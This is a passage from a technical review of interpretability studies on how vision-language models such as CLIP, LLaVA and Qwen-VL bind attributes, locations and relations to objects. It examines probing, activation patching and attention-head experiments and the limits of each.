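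Uselis and colleagues also trained dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects, represented as lists of symbols. The models learned to recognize both individual properties and new combinations of them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to almost perfect when the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. One cosine space can therefore represent both content and binding, at least for simple scenes.

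This doesn't address the arguments about spatial relations and negation. For negation, the proof makes the vector for "not a cat" the exact opposite of the vector for "a cat". "Not a cat" and "not a dog" are therefore as similar as "a cat" and "a dog", although the paper requires the negated pair to be more similar.

### Decodable, aligned or used?

Most of these findings are compatible, because the probes and T5 test whether information can be decoded from one vector, while choosing between captions tests whether that information is aligned across the two encoders. CLIP's score can use binding information only if it is aligned. A generative model that processes CLIP's image features further might be able to use unaligned information too, but successful probes don't show that any model does.

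Binding information may be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) studied DINOv2, an image-only encoder, and concluded that most of the binding information in its image vector is quadratic, so a probe has to multiply coordinates together to read it.

The probe results conflict with the geometric argument. If swapped scenes had identical vectors, no probe could tell them apart. *Is CLIP ideal?* also says that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't help, but LABCLIP re-projects them and succeeds on the artificial scenes. The proof may hold for the idealized space it describes, but CLIP's vectors don't fit that description. LABCLIP loses accuracy on ImageNet, which could indicate a milder trade-off, although its training captions might also explain the loss.

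### When word distance looks like binding

In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for binding in the attention weights of CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use. In "a brown boat and a blue cat", "brown" and "boat" are a related pair, while "brown" and "cat" are unrelated. They used the AUC to measure how well attention in the first layer separates the two kinds of pair. The AUC is the probability that a random related pair gets more attention than a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

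The separation was almost perfect, but related words are usually closer together. "Brown" comes right before "boat" and five words before "cat". Hong and colleagues therefore controlled for distance in two ways:

| Comparison | CLIP-L | CLIP-G |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Effect of distance removed by regression | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Pairs matched by distance | 0.634 | 0.658 |

Matching the distances removes about 70% of the advantage over guessing. The rest may reflect binding, but plausibility could also contribute, because words that often occur together might attract more attention regardless of how the prompt pairs them. Using the same word pairs in both roles would control for plausibility.

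The researchers also hid the attribute word from the first attention layer, which made the requested concept go missing from the generated image 58.5 percentage points more often. This shows that the layer matters for including the concept, but a missing color is a different error from a color on the wrong object.

The caption probes on CLIP have the same problem in a stronger form, because in "red cube and blue sphere" every color is next to its own noun. Their near-perfect accuracy may only mean that the vector records which words were next to each other. Testing the same probes on "the cube next to the blue sphere is red" would help distinguish this from binding, because the color word closest to "cube" is "blue".

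## What do interventions on paired inputs show?

Activation patching can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose one photo shows a puppy on grass, another shows a goat on grass, and the question asks which animal it is. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question about the puppy photo, and the researcher saves its internal states. This is the clean run.
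2. The model answers the same question about the goat photo. This is the corrupted run.
3. The model gets the goat photo again, but the researcher replaces one state, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved state from the puppy run. The later layers continue from there. This is the patched run.
4. The researcher compares how likely the model is to answer "puppy" in the patched and corrupted runs.

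If the probability of "puppy" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the patched run, the patch has restored half of the difference:

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the restoration score. Other studies measure how much the patch changes the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A constant preference for one answer cancels out of that change, as it does in the counting study by Zhou and colleagues.

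### Why a second photo works better than noise

Earlier patching work on BLIP corrupted the image with random noise. In a photo of a puppy on grass, noise removes the whole scene along with the puppy, so a patch can have a large effect just by restoring general visual information. Using a photo of a goat on grass as the corrupted input instead changes the animal and keeps most of the scene intact.

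Noise also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with pairs of photos in BLIP's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The early and middle layers appeared important when they used photo pairs, but only the last layer did when they used noise. When an image generator redrew part of the clean photo to make the second image, the results resembled those from the photo pairs. The comparison doesn't show which method is right, but Golovanevsky and colleagues favor photo pairs, partly because studies of text models had found the middle layers important.

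Stronger evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-4B, a generative model that Salazar and colleagues asked to name an object. They replaced the model's states for all the question's words with those from a run on a different image. The model still named the object in the current image 100% of the time with artificial shapes and 97% with photos, so it wasn't relying on those states. When they instead replaced the image with noise and copied in the same kind of states from a run on the original image, the model named the original object 100% of the time with shapes and 82% with photos.

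The words' states evidently contain the object's identity, but the model uses that information only when the image provides no competing answer. A researcher who relied on noise would conclude that the model normally reads the object from the words. Some studies still use noise, though. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.

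### Pairs that replace something

Golovanevsky and colleagues took the image pairs for their method, NOTICE, from SVO-Probes and two other collections. One, MIT-States, shows the same kind of object in different states, such as a modern and an ancient building. The other shows faces with different emotions. The model had to choose between two answers, and the correct one came first in half of the questions.

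They called a head "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average on all three collections. In BLIP, they labeled head 0 in layer 3 an object detector because it links words to the matching parts of the image. Head 3 in layer 5 mostly attends away from the named object, and head 11 in layer 0 reduces the high attention that uninformative patches otherwise attract. They selected these heads by patching but labeled them by where they attend. The labels also depend on the task, because the layer 5 head stopped suppressing objects when the photos showed faces.

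Finding the same heads on three collections is good evidence that they matter for recognition. But none of the pairs tests binding, because they replace things instead of swapping them. The BLIP results also cover only the questions it answered correctly. On SVO-Probes that was 16.1%, partly because the marking required the exact verb form and capitalization.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) made the image pairs more similar in *V-SEAM*. They started from 12,647 yes-or-no questions in GQA, a large set of questions about annotated photos. They used GPT-4o to suggest a change to an object, attribute or relation, and an editing program to redraw only the relevant part of the photo. A blue shirt might become black, or a person riding a horse might be shown feeding it instead. The researchers inspected the edits and rejected about 10% of them.

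The edited photos stayed close to the originals. The average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original photos was 0.85 to 0.92 on three kinds of question, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 when a generator redrew the whole image. For random noise, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, depending on the strength of the noise.

Patching between the two versions of each input suggested that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another generative model, match objects to words in about layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in about layers 9 to 15. But most of these pairs, like those in NOTICE, test recognition rather than binding. Moving a cat from the left of a sofa to its right is closer to a binding test, but the relation results combine such edits with edits that change the action.

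Wang and colleagues identified attention heads using the unedited photos rather than the image pairs, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. Disabling the ten most helpful heads lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on relation questions from 88.6% to 77.8%, while disabling ten random heads left it at 89.5%. For LLaVA, the drop was smaller, from 83.3% to 79.8%.

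They also found heads that hurt performance. Disabling ten of these raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%. Three of LLaVA's heads were harmful for objects, attributes and relations alike, which might mean they push the model toward "yes" or "no" whatever the question is about. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones also raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points on POPE, a separate test of whether a model can tell if an object is in a photo. This is some evidence that the heads matter on other tests, but POPE doesn't test binding either.

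### Pairs that move an object

Salazar and colleagues used pairs that come closer to testing binding. In their artificial images, one shape stays in the center and another moves to a different side of it. For left-right questions about photos, they mirrored the photo, which keeps the same objects but swaps their sides. The photos came from several datasets, including What's Up.

They ran the model on one image, replaced its states at the question's words with those from its run on the other image, and recorded which image the answer matched. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer matched the image the copied states came from instead of the image it was given.

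| Question | Artificial shapes | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is it in relation to another object? | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Where is it in the image? | 0% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time showed how information moves through the model. For relations, it moves from the image tokens to the question's words in the middle layers, and then to the last token, where the model produces its answer. For recognition, it moves directly from the image tokens to the last token.

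A general push toward "right" can't explain the relation results, because it would help only when "right" was the answer for the other image. If both directions are about equally common, such a push would account for at most about half of the left-right pairs. The pattern also held on each collection of photos and in other models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, so the route for relations is one of the better-replicated findings in this area.

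It is less clear that the pairs isolate the relation. Mirroring a photo usually moves the dog to the other half of the image as well as to the other side of the cat. In the artificial images, the reference shape is always in the center, so the model could answer from the other shape's location in the image alone. The model seems to treat the two questions differently, since it used different routes for them on the artificial shapes. Still, a better pair would keep the dog in place and move the cat from one side of the dog to the other.

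When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition also depended on the question's words, though it did not under some other prompts. A model may therefore process a caption test that lists both options through a different pathway than an open question.

An ablation can make a component look unimportant when the model has a backup. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, recognition accuracy didn't fall, although patching had shown that the model normally uses this route. The model could still get the answer through the question's words, which also attend to the image. Stopping those words from attending to the image lowered accuracy on relations in photos by 34.9 points.

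### Scenes that separate location from answer

Researchers who build their own scenes can design the pair so that a patch that copies a location leads to a different answer from one that copies a color. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) did this in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, using colored shapes and the generative model Qwen2-VL-7B. For example, an image might show a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model must continue the sentence "This is an image with a red square and a". The correct answer is the blue circle, both for this image and for the paired image, in which the two shapes have swapped places.

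If the copied state represents "blue", nothing should change. If it represents "the object on the left", where the blue circle is in the second image, the model should retrieve the color of the left object in the first image and answer "red". That answer is wrong for both images, so the patch can't have copied it. Assouel and colleagues found heads with this effect mainly in layers 18 to 21. Using a second pair, in which one object changed but stayed in the same location, they found heads that retrieve the object's features, mainly in layers 21 to 27.

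The model appears to find an object's location and then use it as an index to look up the object's features. To test this, researchers used scenes with four objects and altered the keys of the image tokens, the vectors an attention head searches to select what it reads. When they added the average difference between two locations to the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model reported the other object's color 93% to 99% of the time.

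They also studied scenes in which objects share colors and shapes, where binding errors are more common. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinct and 59% when they shared features. Replacing one of the last token's states with its average over the easier scenes with the same target location raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. This fits the idea that the model had failed to represent the location correctly. But the replacement supplies the location, which might help even if the original error had another cause.

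The first pair varies only which object is where, and the arbitrary colors rule out plausibility as an explanation. Each object's color and shape move together, so the pair doesn't vary which color goes with which shape. The study also used only one model and simple drawings.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied newer Qwen3-VL models with rows of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The model had to name the letter inside a given shape. Their two runs differ in both the image and the question, so these aren't minimal pairs. Instead, they chose the letters so that the answer reveals what the patch carried. Here is a simplified example:

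| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target image, question about the star | Star, T | Heart, P | Circle, K | Square, R |
| Source image, question about the heart | Circle, A | Square, B | Heart, D | Star, C |

Without a patch, the model should output T for the target. With a patch, it should output D if the state copied from the source run contains the finished answer, K if the state contains only the location "panel 3", P if the state contains the request for a heart, and R if the state contains the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4.

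Copying the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 led to K 85.9% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 random heads from the same layers. These heads therefore turn the request and the image into a location. Gandikota and colleagues then tested the request and the image separately. Copying the queries of certain heads led to P 81.0% of the time, and copying the image keys for those heads led to R 83.1% of the time.

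They ranked the heads on 200 pairs, chose how many to use on another 100, and reported results on 500 new ones. The same heads worked when the question named a color instead of a shape, and similar heads appeared in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Because the letters are arbitrary, familiar combinations can't explain the heads' effect. These results are some of the best evidence so far for components that link one property of an object to another, although the link runs through the object's location. They report that the mechanism also holds for natural photographs, but the main result is so clear because the letter swaps are controlled.

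### Where does the location information come from?

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the location information in five generative models. Their images show three objects in a row or column, and the model has to name the object on a given side of another. They also made 1,074 composite images, each joining two What's Up photos around a shared object.

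One experiment replaced the image tokens for a red square on the left with those for a red square on the right, and the tokens for a blue square on the right with those for a blue square on the left. The colors stayed where they were, so only the location information changed. Replacing only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer. Also replacing the tokens for the strips of background above and below the squares did, even when the replacement was made before the language model's first layer. The image encoder must therefore have put much of the location information in the background tokens.

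To see whether the language model could also produce this information, Cui and colleagues removed it from the image tokens. They took each square's tokens from an image in which it appeared alone in the center, and the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell a lot but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Patching the squares' tokens now changed the answer in the middle layers, roughly layers 11 to 20. They conclude that the image encoder is the main source and the language model a backup. As with the noise images, this experiment shows what the model can do without its usual information, not how much the backup normally contributes.

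They then tested the model on 2,687 COCO photos, asking it how two objects were arranged. They trained probes to recognize objects' positions, then added the probes' directions to all the image tokens to strengthen the location signal.

| Change to the image tokens | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 60% |
| Random directions added | 57% | 65% |
| Position directions added | 72% | 82% |

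The position directions corrected 54.5% of Qwen's errors. Qwen had been wrong on 40% of the photos, so these corrections account for the entire 22-point gain, and almost no correct answers became wrong. This is probably because Cui and colleagues chose the strength separately for each photo. When the only choices are left and right, changing a wrong answer is likely to correct it, so trying several strengths makes success easier. The random directions provide a useful comparison, and the gains reportedly persisted when the researchers chose the strength on separate photos. Location information therefore seems to matter in ordinary photos, but these figures probably overstate how much the method would help in practice.

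Adding directions from a probe trained on horizontal positions corrected 33% of the errors about vertical positions, almost as many as adding directions from a vertical probe (35%). Cui and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared code for order. It could also mean that the added directions strengthen spatial information in general, a less specific claim about binding.

These studies mostly vary where objects are, not which object has which color. An exception is *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which uses image pairs in which the objects stay in the same places but have opposite colors. Exchanging the states of the word "backpack" between the runs on the two images had no effect, while exchanging the states of the color words in the middle layers changed the answer. The paper suggests that a color word's state records where that color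 is, and that the model compares that location with the object's.

Similar pairs should be possible with real photos. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes 64 photos with two marked objects and changes the hue of one object in each to red or blue, without altering any other pixels. Swapping the colors of the two objects instead would make a pair that differs only in binding.

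### Few interventions use the caption datasets

Very few interventions on models' internal computations use ARO, Winoground or SugarCrepe items. An ablation of BindCLIP by Song and colleagues may be the only published one that covers ARO and SugarCrepe, and perhaps none uses Winoground to search for responsible components. The datasets are awkward for this purpose because ARO and SugarCrepe lack paired images and Winoground's paired images are not closely matched.

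With a single image, the researcher has to patch between two statements, so the model's preferences can again affect the result. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5, which accepted 78% of absurd statements about images as true. Thube copied states from a run in which the model rejected one statement into a run in which it accepted another, and this corrected the answer 23% of the time. The copied states might have carried information about the image or a general tendency to answer "false". Thube attributes the largest effects to cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, so the claimed location of the effects is also doubtful.

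BindCLIP's scorer has a table of weights for how strongly each caption word goes with each image patch. In their ablation, Song and colleagues kept the total weight of every word and patch but removed the information about which words went with which patches. If "mug" had been assigned to one patch and "grass" mostly to another, the ablation would spread both words over the patches in the same proportions.

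On their own test pairs, made from COCO photos, accuracy fell by 9.5 points overall. The four spatial tests lost between 4.7 and 14.3 points each, while replaced objects, replaced attributes, negations and role swaps lost at most 2.6 points. They conclude that the assignment encodes the spatial arrangement. This is right for BindCLIP but not very surprising, because its spatial measurements depend on where the table places the words that differ between the captions, and they contain almost no information if every word has the same distribution over the patches. The result also comes from a scorer trained on top of CLIP, so it doesn't show how CLIP itself works.

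The small drop in performance on role swaps is more informative. Telling who is chasing whom should require information about which word goes with which part of the image, yet BindCLIP did nearly as well without it. The model may have relied on the captions' wording, or it may have been poor at role swaps to begin with.

The ARO results raise the same doubt. Removing the assignment lowered accuracy on relations by 0.97 points, less than a third of BindCLIP's 3.44-point gain over CLIP, and raised accuracy on attribution by 0.88 points. Song and colleagues explain that the scorer can answer attribution items from what is present in the image, but both captions in those items name the same objects and attributes, so presence alone can't show which caption is correct. They also report that no other benchmark split lost accuracy, which would include SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. BindCLIP's gains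 on attributes therefore don't seem to depend on the part of the scorer meant to do the binding.
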